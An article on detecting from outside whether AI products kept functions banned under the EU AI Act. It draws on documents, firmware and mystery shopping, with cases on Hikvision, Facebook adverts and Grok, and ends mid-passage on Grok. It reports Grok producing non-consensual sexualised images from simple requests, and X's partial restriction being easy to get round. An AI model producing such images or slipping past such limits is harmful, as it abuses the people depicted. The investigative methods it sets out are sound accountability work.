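# Detecting from outside whether a deployed AI product quietly kept a prohibited capability

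## What it means to keep a banned capability quietly

A prohibited capability is a function that a law, an order or a binding pledge forbids an AI product to offer. A company that sold such a function before the ban can delete it, hide it, restrict it to certain customers or keep selling it under a new name, and people outside the company often cannot tell which it did. Detection from outside means finding out without seeing the company's code, model or internal records. Researchers, journalists and regulators do this by reading what the company publishes, buying and using the product, and sending it test inputs and studying its outputs.

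The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, provides two good examples of prohibited capabilities. Article 5 lists practices that the EU considers too harmful to allow. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, including one on inferring people's emotions at work and in education. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material, meaning realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. Companies that breach Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The higher figure is the limit for larger companies. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect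 Today*, notes that the lower figure is the limit for small and medium-sized firms, but that this reduction doesn't extend to "small mid-caps", the next size up, under Article 5.

Article 5 does not require companies to report, register or certify that they have removed a banned function. The Act's paperwork requirements apply instead to high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet set requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that added the newest bans, kept that division. Its rules on conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements) concern high-risk systems, and its rules on the EU database concern systems in or near that class. This makes some sense, since registering a banned product would mean admitting a violation. But the result is silent compliance, in which nobody has to declare or prove the removal. Neither a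 vendor that deleted its emotion reader in January 2025 nor one that left it running has filed anything about the removal.

Emotion recognition outside work and education is lawful but counts as high-risk. The main duties for high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027, so for now even these lawful counterparts of the banned product leave few records.

Enforcement has not filled the gap. No authority had yet taken enforcement action under the Act when the think tank Future of Privacy Forum opened its series on the bans with *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In April 2026, Scott told buyers of call-centre software in *EU AI Act Shock*, a polemical trade-press article, that vendors had pitched them "agent wellbeing" dashboards that read emotional state from voice data. A week before the newest bans took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia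 still lacked a proper framework to enforce them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

### What the emotion ban makes an investigator prove

The Commission published guidelines on the original eight bans in February 2025. They are non-binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the bans authoritatively. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal commentary on the guidelines, lists four conditions that must all be met for the emotion recognition ban to apply: someone must place the system on the market, put it into service to infer emotions, or use it; the system must infer emotions; it must do so at work or in education; and neither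 the medical nor the safety exception may apply.

An outsider with a working copy of the software can settle only whether it infers emotions, and even that takes care because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Inferring emotions from written text is not banned, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, but inferring them from keystrokes is, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. So a product may lawfully detect anger in a chat transcript but not in an employee's voice, though the dashboard may show the same word in both cases. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a camera that warns a lorry driver who is nodding off is allowed.

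Place and purpose are harder to see from outside. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice as an example of the banned practice. The law firm Covington notes in *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) that the ban does not apply if the same call centre tracks its customers' anger, yet both voices are on the same telephone line. For mixed cases, the Commission's guidelines contain little beyond the requirement that no employees are tracked and that there are sufficient safeguards. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum calls this treatment superficial.

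The exceptions also depend on purpose. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property. Proving that a product recognises anger therefore does little to show whether it is legal until the investigator also knows whose anger it recognises, where, and for what purpose. Investigators can find that evidence in contracts, sales pitches and settings, or get it from a worker who has seen their own score.

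The Future of Privacy Forum also found it unclear whether the ban covers a product for which emotion inference is a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that can also infer how the speakers feel. This may be the most important gap for quiet retention, because a function that a company keeps after a ban is quite likely to be a secondary one.

### What the ban on intimate material makes an investigator prove

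The newer ban is defined by what the system produces. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. It does not cover cartoonish depictions, nudes that show no identifiable person, or edits that don't change how much of the body an existing picture exposes. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception only where national law recognises a "without right" defence, such as for authorities investigating a crime.

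A system's output is not by itself a breach. Article 5(1a) divides responsibility between the provider (the company that places the system on the market) and the deployer (the organisation or person that uses it). A deployer breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it in two cases.

In one kind of case, the system is intended to produce the banned output. A "nudification" app is an example, and its name, advertising and buttons may be strong evidence of that purpose.

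The other case concerns general-purpose products rather than dedicated nudification tools. In early 2026, according to The Brussels Times, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. For such a product, the investigator has to show that the banned output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" which a user can get without significant technical modification. The investigator also has to show that the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

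Under Recital 12 in the European Union amendment's explanatory preamble, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A single bad image therefore does not prove a breach. A stronger case would include a repeated result obtained by ordinary means, a comparison with what other providers block, and a dated retest after someone had reported the problem. Making the output may itself be a crime, which limits who can gather such evidence and how. The standard is also unsettled. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

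### Ability, safeguard and availability

Under Recital 12, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images, video and audio. The EU therefore accepted that a lawful image model may be able to produce content that the law forbids the product to deliver.

Ability is what a model could do if nothing stopped it. A safeguard is a measure that stops the model from using an ability it still has; the recital's examples include refusal training, output filters and detection of abusive users. Availability is whether a given person can get the function on a given surface (the app, the website, or the API through which other software sends requests). Neither ban prohibits ability by itself. The emotion ban mostly concerns availability, meaning who sells the function, to whom, and for use on whom. The ban on intimate material concerns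 availability and, for products not built to produce such material, the quality of the safeguard.

After a ban, then, a function can be in any of five states.

| State | What the company did | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Removed the model or code that performed the function | Nothing in the product, perhaps some old marketing |
| Switched off | Kept the model or code but disabled it for every customer | The same as deletion, apart from leftovers such as a dead menu item |
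| Blocked by a safeguard | Left the ability in place and added measures to stop its use | Refusals or altered outputs, and now and then a failure of the block |
| Gated | Offers the function only to some users, by region, price tier, contract or vetting | Nothing from outside the gate, a working function from inside |
| Renamed | Sells the same function under another label | A working function whose description avoids the banned word |

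Deleting a banned function ends any breach, but neither ban requires deletion. A company that switches the function off for everyone probably complies too, since Article 5 forbids supplying and using a system, and a disabled function is neither supplied nor used. Covington notes, however, that "putting into service" includes in-house deployment, so a firm that hides its emotion reader from customers but runs it on its own staff is in breach. The function also has to be off for every customer, and one that a client's administrator can turn back on is only gated.

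For image generators, the amendment's drafters mainly had safeguards in mind, and whether a safeguarded capability is legal depends on how well the safeguard works. The rules for emotion inference are less exact. Under the 2025 guidelines, as Covington summarises them, providers of general-purpose systems should build in safeguards against banned uses, forbid deployers to use the system in those ways, and give them instructions on human oversight. The Commission therefore expects a contract clause among other measures, but a tester cannot detect the clause from the product's behaviour, and one who ignores it may get a full emotional profile from a voice clip.

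Gating, or restricting who can use a capability, can be a way to comply with a ban or to hide a breach, depending on who has access. A vendor can lawfully offer voice-based emotion scores only outside the EU, or only for customers' voices, but breaks the law if it sells them to European employers under private contracts. The vendor's website could look identical to a visitor in either case. Supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity counts as making it available, whether or not anyone pays and whether it is supplied through an API, through the cloud or as a component in another firm's product. For systems intended to make intimate imagery lawfully, recital 12 effectively requires gating through appropriate means of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent.

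Of the ways to keep a banned capability, renaming it leaves the most room for legal argument. Vendors promise to detect sentiment, tone, engagement, stress or empathy, and CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* complains that buyers and sellers use such labels for very different functions. Renaming a prohibited function does not make it legal. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the guidelines treat "attitude" as equivalent to "emotion" to stop companies from evading the ban by changing words, and Wolters Kluwer interprets the guidelines as prohibiting general stress monitoring.

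The more promising way around the ban is to claim a narrower function. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the example that detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. Wolters Kluwer warns that developers may present a product as a detector of visible expressions when it actually draws conclusions about inner states. Before the guidelines appeared, the law firm Bird & Bird asked in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* what happens when the software reports the smile and a human manager infers the happiness. The text of the Act gave no clear answer. The label matters less to an investigator than the input and the output: whether the product analyses the sound of the voice or only the transcript, and whether it returns "raised voice" or "angry".

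### What a positive and a negative finding are worth

One confirmed positive result shows that the function exists. If a tester plays an employee's voice to a product, rules out that it is working from the transcript, and the product returns "angry", then the product infers emotions from voice, whatever the company has published. The inferences need not be accurate. Doubts about the reliability of emotion recognition were one of the EU's reasons for the ban, so a vendor could hardly use poor accuracy as a defence. The finding holds for the account, surface and date of the test, and negative results elsewhere do not overturn it. The legal elements of place, purpose or inadequate safeguards still need separate proof.

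A negative finding is much weaker evidence. A tester who tries a product and doesn't find the function has learned only that this user couldn't reach it in that way on that day. All five states in the table can produce this result, including the renamed one if the tester searched for the old name. Testing from more kinds of account and over a longer time leaves fewer places where the function could still be, but it can't rule the function out, because the investigator cannot list every contract, region and setting under which the company might supply it.

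How much this matters differs between the two bans. A company may offer emotion inference only under business contracts that outsiders will never be offered, in which case a hundred failed attempts on the public version reveal almost nothing about what employers receive. For a publicly available image generator, the legal question depends partly on how easily users can get the banned output. A well-designed series of failed attempts is therefore directly relevant, even though it cannot show that the model has lost the ability.

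## Reading what the company publishes: marketing, demos, manuals and app code

Testers may not have access to a function that a company sells only under business contracts, but the company still has to describe it to buyers and give programmers a manual for connecting it to their own software. Public bodies also often publish what they order. Investigators can collect all of these documents without using the product. They are good evidence that a function existed, but not that it was removed.

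### Building the word list

The search starts with the words a seller might use for emotion recognition. EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, told the Dutch data protection authority that people cannot always agree on a single term even for the field, and gave "sentiment analysis" as one candidate. Scott mentions vocal stress analysis, engagement analytics and "expression detection".

For each product, the investigator should also note whether it analyses a voice, a face or only written text, since the Commission's guidelines leave text outside the ban. Text products are still worth keeping on file because the Court of Justice could read the ban more widely. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) points out that Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, does not itself mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit to biometric data from the Act's definition of an emotion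 recognition system.

Buyers have their own terms for these capabilities. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, maps the suppliers of Chinese state surveillance. It draws on 346,298 procurement records from Hong Kong, Inner Mongolia, Tibet and Xinjiang, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). C4ADS found the records by searching for terms that officials use, such as "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm", which a search for "ethnicity recognition" would have missed.

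Programmers' terms are often the plainest. A company can quickly rename a function in its marketing, but renaming an API field can break every customer program that uses it. Old, blunt names therefore tend to remain in manuals after the company has switched to softer ones on its sales pages.

### Collecting, dating and comparing

Investigators should check product pages and demonstration videos in every language, because a company may advertise a function at home that it never mentions abroad. Manuals and software development kits (packages of ready-made code for programmers) show what other software can request from the product.

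Where the law allows it, an investigator can also unpack the app package, the file that a phone or computer installs, and search it for menu text, function names, bundled recognition models and the addresses of servers the app contacts. If the analysis runs on the company's server, the package may contain little more than the code that uploads the recording. A leftover label may also belong to a function that the company switched off long ago. Comparing the last version before a ban with the first one after it helps with both problems. If the word "emotion" disappears but the app still uploads the same audio and still has fields for the same scores, the company more likely renamed the function than removed it.

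Tenders, in which public bodies invite companies to bid, describe what a buyer wants. In 2019 IPVM, an American trade publication on video surveillance, collected Chinese police tenders that required cameras to recognise Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. The tenders showed a growing market, but IPVM could not tell from them which companies supplied the technology. Signed contracts can identify the suppliers.

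Job advertisements can reveal projects that a company has not announced. *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities* describes how a recruitment agency's advertisements led the publication IPVM to a project that the camera maker Hikvision was running at a paramilitary base in Xinjiang. Such advertisements show what a company is working on, but rarely what a finished product does.

Every item needs a date, the address where the investigator found it, and preferably a copy in a public archive that others can check. A 2024 sales page for a product that reads employees' moods describes something that was legal at the time. Only a capture from after 2 February 2025, when the ban took effect, is evidence of whether the vendor kept offering it.

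The last step is to ask the company narrow questions whose answers can be checked: which products and versions had the function, when the company removed it, whether it deleted the code or disabled it, and whether a customer's administrator can turn it back on. Scott advises buyers to put such questions in writing and to ask whether the function is on by default in European deployments. A buyer can also ask for a demonstration. Archiving has to come before asking, because some companies delete the evidence when they receive the questions.

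### Hikvision and ethnic-minority recognition

Hikvision, a state-controlled Chinese company, is one of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras. Its case is the fullest public record of a company saying it had removed a function, in this case recognising Uyghurs, while outsiders kept finding documents that described it. China did not ban the function, and IPVM reports that the police ministry's guidelines on face recognition included it. But Hikvision told the public that the function was gone, so outsiders had the same task as with a prohibited capability.

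In May 2018 IPVM reported that Hikvision had shown software at a conference in China that labelled people as belonging to an ethnic minority or not. By late June the part about ethnic minorities was gone from the video on the conference's website, according to Security Today's *AI, Racial Profiling Put Credibility at Risk* (2018), but somebody had saved the original. The recording is good evidence that Hikvision demonstrated the function. It doesn't show whether customers could buy it, because companies also demonstrate prototypes. In April 2019 an unnamed source told The New York Times that Hikvision had offered the function to customers and had begun phasing it out in 2018, which is some evidence that it was for sale.

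In November 2019 IPVM found a page on Hikvision's Chinese website for a camera that could determine a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", with a stated accuracy of at least 90%. Hikvision deleted the page within days of IPVM's inquiry and did not comment. Google had first indexed the page in April 2019, and the page gave the same date for its last update. It was therefore probably not left over from before Hikvision supposedly began to withdraw such functions, although its writer could have copied an old specification. The page proves that Hikvision advertised Uyghur recognition in a particular camera months after the withdrawal supposedly began, but not that the camera could recognise Uyghurs or achieve the stated accuracy.

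Hikvision first addressed the matter publicly in July 2020, in a statement to the Danish newspaper Politiken. According to IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*, the company wrote that its recognition function "was not focused on any single ethnic group", that a firmware update had removed it, and that it was "no longer available in current products". The statement confirmed that the function had existed. Until then, the evidence for it had been outsiders' captures and an anonymous source.

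The statement was much weaker evidence that Hikvision had removed the function. Hikvision gave Politiken no proof, and installed cameras would keep the function unless somebody applied the update. A function "not focused on any single ethnic group" sounds like the 2018 software rather than a camera that could pick out Uyghurs, so, as IPVM noted, Hikvision could have withdrawn the older function and still be selling the newer one. Removing the function from the firmware, which is the software inside the device, also wouldn't prevent a company from running the same kind of analysis on a server.

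Comparing the firmware before and after the update could have tested part of the claim. A reader commenting on IPVM's article asked whether anyone could download the files to check, and whether government customers received a separate version. Because they might have, a clean public download would not show what the police had installed.

In December 2022 the authorities of Chengmai County, on the island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million surveillance project. IPVM obtained the 85-page contract and reported on it in July 2023. The contract specified Hikvision analysis software with Uyghur detection as part of the "Standard Configuration", according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*. Candid.Technology reports that the software sorted people into "unknown", "non-minority" and "Uyghur".

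A contract is better evidence than an advertisement, because a customer has agreed to pay for what is in it. But The China Project later corrected its article to say that the county had not awarded the contract directly to Hikvision. Another supplier could have copied the description from an outdated data sheet, and only delivery records or the installed software would show what the county received. The contract therefore doesn't fully support IPVM's conclusion that Hikvision "can and does supply" the function. Kondi found that Chinese surveillance projects rely largely on domestic distributors, although Hikvision remains one of the main manufacturers supplying them, so the same uncertainty probably affects many similar cases.

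In October 2023 IPVM found the function in a manual for Hikvision's iSecure Center, a platform on which business partners can set up analytics for purposes such as parking management and fever screening. The platform's API guide, which was online, listed the question "are they an ethnic minority" and the field a program would use to request the answer, "isEthnic". IPVM asked Hikvision about it on 20 October and received no reply. Hikvision had deleted the guide by the time IPVM published its report on 24 October (Rollet and Kashga, *China*, 2023).

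This is the strongest of the documents. Hikvision published it for people who would build working systems from it, more than three years after the statement to Politiken. It also concerned a software platform, which an update to camera firmware would not necessarily have changed. An innocent explanation is still possible, because companies sometimes leave a field that no longer works in an API so that customers' older programs don't crash. The only way to find out whether this field still worked was to call the API and check what it returned.

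Another case in November 2023 drew Hikvision's broadest denial. The company had won a tender for a "Smart Campus" at Minjiang University in Fujian province. The specifications included "Assisted Analysis Of Ethnic Minority Students", with an automatic alert when a student's dining records suggested fasting during Ramadan, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese biometric surveillance developers Nuctech, Hikvision under scrutiny again*. The system was also meant to track these students' library loans and passport use, among other things.

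Hikvision replied on 10 November, the day after it received IPVM's questions, in a letter to its business partners titled *IMPORTANT* (2023). The company confirmed that a subsidiary was the project's general contractor. It wrote that the subsidiary and the university had examined the conflict with human rights principles during tendering, that the features "were not included in the list of requests", and that nobody had developed or deployed them. It added that none of the products it offered included ethnic recognition or analysis.

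The tender and the letter can both be accurate if the two sides dropped the requirement before they settled the final order. That order, or the university's record of what it accepted on delivery, could settle this, but Hikvision's letter contains neither. The general denial came 17 days after IPVM's report on the API guide and does not mention the guide. It covers "product offerings", which may not include software written for a single customer. An alert based on dining records needs no face recognition, so even removing the feature from every camera would not have ruled out such an alert.

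Together, the documents make it hard to believe that Hikvision had completely removed ethnic recognition by July 2020. They come from different sources, a county's contract and the company's own manual, and concern software that Hikvision's statement about firmware did not clearly cover. But none of them shows a Hikvision product classifying a face after that date. A journalist can responsibly report that Hikvision's removal claim conflicts with its own later documentation. To report that the function was still running, the journalist would need a test of the product or a witness who had used it.

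Hikvision's habit of deleting pages is weaker evidence than it may appear. After IPVM reported on the company's activities in Xinjiang, Hikvision took down a map that showed a research centre there, and the agency's job advertisements disappeared too. The company then told IPVM that it had no research institute in Xinjiang and had "corrected any information to the contrary". A company may delete a page because it is embarrassing, because it is wrong or, often, for both reasons. The deletion does show that the company received the question and knew which page it concerned, so it would be difficult for the company to claim ignorance later.

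### How documents mislead

Some Russian cases show the errors more clearly because most of the companies replied. In 2021, IPVM and Reuters investigated four face recognition suppliers whose public material described ethnicity detection. Neither could confirm that the Russian police used it. IPVM published the companies' replies in *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm*.

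Some sellers advertise more than they deliver. The supplier Tevian said ethnicity classification was not very popular and often served as a "check mark" in a list of algorithms for comparison with competitors. Some of its main customers sold video software that did not support the function, so their users could not use it. NtechLab, which listed ethnicity among its product's features, said it had never delivered the function to a customer. VisionLabs said it had sold no licences for its "ethnicity estimator" since developing it in 2018, and that it used the tool to check that its face recognition worked equally well across races.

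These companies had an obvious motive to play the function down, and a vendor can truthfully say it never sold a function that its customers nevertheless have. AxxonSoft, the fourth company, said that the ethnicity function in its own product came from the recognition engines of Tevian and VisionLabs. VisionLabs' statement that it never sold the function may still be true, for instance if AxxonSoft received it as part of the engine, without a separate licence. Tevian supplied it that way and admitted that it did not know which of its partners used it.

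AxxonSoft's documentation also changed before its software did. After IPVM's inquiry, the company said it had removed all references to ethnicity analytics from its documentation and was still working on a version of the software with the function disabled. Anyone who read the manual in that interval would have found no mention of the function, although customers still had it. On 12 July 2021 the company said it had disabled the function. AxxonSoft was open about this order of events, which is not suspicious in itself because editing a manual is quicker than releasing new software. But a company that wanted to keep the function could edit the manual and leave the software unchanged, and its manual would look the same.

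The opposite error comes from pages that stay online after the function is removed. Companies leave old brochures up, resellers copy them, and search engines and archives keep them findable for years. A match on an old page is a reason to look further, and it is stronger evidence if the company updated the page after the ban or if the current manual explains how to switch the function on.

Readers can also mistake what a field is for. IPVM found that an API guide from Dahua, another Chinese camera maker, specified a Uyghur man whose religion was Islam, in a security platform for housing estates. A camera can't detect a person's religion, so at least that entry probably came from a form or an official register. This is disturbing, but it is not evidence that software inferred anything from a face. Whether a value was inferred or entered could decide a case under the EU's emotion ban, because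 a field called "mood" might hold a score computed from an employee's voice or an answer the employee typed into a survey.

Shortly after a ban, leftover pages probably cause many false alarms. Later, companies learn which words attract attention, so finding nothing becomes weaker evidence that the capability is gone. In 2019 IPVM found no other Chinese camera openly advertised as having Uyghur recognition, even though police were asking for it in tenders, and suspected that manufacturers were censoring themselves.

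### Emotion recognition at work: no survey yet

Nobody appears to have published a systematic survey in 2025 or 2026 of which vendors still advertise workplace emotion recognition in the EU. The boldest claim comes from Scott, who wrote in April 2026 that a "stunning number" of vendors were still selling it, demonstrating it at trade shows and writing it into contracts. Scott also wrote that a handful of vendors had quietly removed sentiment and engagement displays from their European versions. Both claims are unproven, because the article doesn't name any vendors or products or explain how anyone counted them.

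Both claims are testable. A survey could use archived pages to list vendors that offered voice or face analysis for employees before February 2025, so that the sample did not depend on which of them still advertise it. Researchers would then capture each vendor's current product pages and manuals, from inside and outside the EU, and record what input each function analyses, what it returns, and whether it applies to employees or to customers. Two people should classify each product independently, because the result depends heavily on whether "engagement" means an inferred emotion or a count of how often somebody spoke.

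Such a survey would produce a list of products to investigate and show fairly well how the industry's language had changed, but it could not measure compliance. If half of the vendors had dropped the word "emotion", some would have removed the function and others only the word, and the survey alone would not show which.

### When a missing notice proves nothing

A duty to publish may not solve this problem. New York City tried one for hiring software, with discouraging results. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also post a summary of the results "clearly and conspicuously" on their website and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law does not forbid the tools,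 even if they turn out to be biased.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that about five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, searched for these documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%). The paper explains why nobody could conclude from these low figures that employers were widely breaking the law, even though AI was already widespread in recruitment.

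The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. In practice, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that weighted the score most heavily among its criteria would have to publish anything. Each employer sets that weight in its internal procedures. The employer also decides whether the law applies and doesn't have to publish that decision, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge it.

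An employer without a notice might therefore use no such tool, or might have concluded that the tool it uses falls outside the law. It might have sent its notice by email or post, which the law allows. Less innocently, it might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be withholding a completed audit to limit its legal risk. The document might also be on a page that the students did not find. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an investigator has no evidence of compliance and no way to establish a breach. Researchers could count the employers that had complied, but could not tell how many of the rest had failed to.

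The audits that employers did publish may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the least-selected group of applicants was chosen at more than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. American regulators often treat a lower figure as a sign of possible discrimination. Employers with worse results had good reason not to publish, because a discrimination case could cost them far more than the maximum penalty under Local Law 144, which was about $547,500 a year. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later studied the published audits, but such research cannot cover employers that published none.

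The city's own inspectors did not do well either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller released an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

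A gap that wide suggests that the count depends heavily on who reads the sites and how carefully, so any survey of company websites should report how often two independent readers agreed. The larger figure counts potential breaches, not proven ones, and one company may account for several. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

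The department initially relied on complaints to enforce the law, but *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints from the law's first months. This is unsurprising because applicants who receive no notice seldom know that software has scored them. The department has since promised more proactive enforcement.

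## Mystery shopping: buying and testing the product as an ordinary customer

An investigator who has found a suspicious field in a manual still needs to know whether the function works and whether the company will supply it to the people the law protects. Mystery shopping can answer both questions. The tester poses as an ordinary customer and records what the seller offers or delivers. This usually means a sales call and a demonstration for business software, but testing a public chatbot or image generator may take only a free account and a typed request.

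The secrecy matters because a vendor can refuse a journalist and sell to an employer on the same afternoon.

### The protocol

The tester should pose as a customer to whom the law forbids the sale. For the EU's emotion-recognition ban, that is an employer in the EU asking about its own staff. The invented employer needs a working website, a matching email address and a believable budget, or the salesperson may never call back. The tester should invent little else, because each extra detail could change the salesperson's answer, and the tester may later have to justify each deception.

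Testers should write the script before the first call and put the same questions to every vendor in the same order. They should start with an open question about what the software measures, then ask plainly for the banned function. They should ask about what the vendor sells today, because an eager salesperson may offer to build whatever the customer describes. If the vendor says no, the tester should note the answer and move on, since a yes obtained by arguing mostly reflects the tester's persistence.

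A plain request is also a suitable test for the EU's ban on intimate material, because for general-purpose products the ban depends partly on what users can get without significant technical modification.

A salesperson's "yes" doesn't prove that the product has the capability, so the next step is to buy it, open a trial account or at least see a demonstration. A trial account is better than a demonstration because the tester chooses the inputs. In a demonstration, the seller controls the screen and may be showing a prototype, a recording or an account set up for another country. Some demonstrations can still be checked. In 2022, three journalists posing as a client's representatives secretly filmed a demonstration by Team Jorge, an Israeli group that sold disinformation and hacking services. The group's leader sent a message from somebody else's account, and the reporters later traced it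 to its recipient. A buyer of emotion software can more simply ask the seller to run it on a recording the buyer provides.

The record should give the date and time, the country of the connection, the type of account, the surface, the software version, the exact input and the unedited output. It should also include failures, sorted into refusals, error messages, demands for payment and replies that ignore the request, because only a refusal suggests that the company meant to block the function.

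Two checks guard against testers' mistakes. The first is a positive control, a test on a product known to have the function. For example, if a tool that lawfully scores callers' emotions detects anger in the test recording, the recording is good enough to use on other products. If it detects none, a negative result from another product means little. The second check is to have another tester, who doesn't know what the first one heard, repeat the approach to the vendor under a different name and preferably with a different salesperson.

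### An invented example: one call centre and twenty vendors

Suppose testers pose as a call centre in Ireland with 300 agents and ask twenty vendors whether their software can score agents' emotions. Before the demonstrations, the testers have two actors record the same sentence calmly and angrily, and set both versions to the same volume. Software that reads only the transcript should give both versions the same score. The testers then play the angry version once on the agent's side of the line and once on the caller's side, because the EU ban protects only the agent.

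All the figures in this table are made up.

| Code | Typical answer | Vendors | What the demonstrations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | "We don't sell that for employees in the EU" | 8 | Seven trial accounts had no such function; one had a setting that switched it on |
| Offered openly | "Yes, every agent gets an anger score" | 2 | One product scored agents' voices; the other vendor had only slides |
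| Offered under another name | "We call it agent wellbeing" | 5 | Two products inferred emotions from the voice, two counted pauses and interruptions, one read only the transcript |
| Offered only outside the EU | "Your American office could have it" | 3 | Two products kept it off for EU accounts; one let the customer change the region |
| No answer | No reply to three messages | 2 | No demonstration |

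A reporter who relied only on the vendors' answers would name the two that offered the function openly, and would be wrong about one of them. In demonstrations, five products scored agents' emotions for an EU employer, and four of these came from vendors that had refused, used another name for the function or claimed to sell it only abroad. Of the five products offered under another name, three did nothing that the ban clearly covers. The "refused" row excludes vendors that never replied, because they may only have considered a 300-seat call centre too small.

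The codes for classifying salespeople's answers need written rules, because salespeople improvise. If one salesperson refuses and a colleague at the same company offers a second tester "engagement scoring", the testers should report both answers and try the product. A salesperson can also seem to refuse by saying that the function is off by default, then explain who can turn it on. Two people should code the call notes independently, as in a survey of company websites.

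Even good results support only limited conclusions. The seven vendors whose refusals held up might still offer the function to a bank with 30,000 agents. The testers can generalize from five products out of eighteen to the whole industry only if they drew the twenty vendors at random from a reasonably complete list.

### Facebook's housing adverts, 2016 and 2017

The best-known American precedent is a test of Facebook's advertising tools by the newsroom ProPublica. US law forbids housing adverts that discriminate by race, but Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", a label it inferred from users' activity on the site. In October 2016 ProPublica bought an advert in Facebook's housing category, aimed at people looking for a home, and excluded users with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. Angwin and Parris described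 the purchase in *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* (2016).

Facebook said it would stop advertisers from using these categories for housing, jobs and credit, and in February 2017 it announced new systems to enforce this. In November 2017 ProPublica tested Facebook again by buying dozens of rental housing adverts that excluded groups including African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every advert, nearly all within minutes, as Angwin, Tobin and Varner reported in *Facebook (Still) Letting Housing Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* (2017). Facebook blamed a technical failure and said the adverts should have triggered extra review.

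ProPublica did not need to learn who eventually saw the adverts, because the banned function was the option to exclude people, and buying the adverts showed that Facebook still sold it. The second round was arguably more useful than the first. In 2016 Facebook could say that it had not foreseen the problem, but by 2017 it had announced a fix that anyone could check by buying an advert. Facebook had also changed the label to "multicultural affinity" in the meantime, so a tester who searched only for the old name might have concluded that the option was gone.

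ProPublica bought more adverts and excluded more groups in 2017 than in the first round. These differences don't affect the finding that the repair had failed, but they would have mattered if Facebook had blocked some of the adverts and ProPublica had wanted to measure the improvement.

### What X announced about Grok in January 2026

Many more people tested Grok in early 2026, and the same problem appeared on a larger scale. Grok's maker, xAI, which has the same owner as the social network X, announced restrictions on some ways of using Grok and left others open. People can use Grok by addressing the @Grok account in public posts on X, through a chatbot and editing tools inside X, in a separate Grok app, and on Grok.com. Its image and video generator is called Grok Imagine.

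By late December 2025, users were replying to other people's photos and asking @Grok to undress the person shown. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes a sample of 20,000 images that @Grok produced between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Simple requests were enough to get @Grok to produce such images.

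X introduced its first restriction on 9 January, when users on X began getting replies from Grok that generating or editing images required a paid subscription. The separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that the restriction on X stopped only free users who asked in public replies, and that they could still use the editing tools on X's website and in its app.

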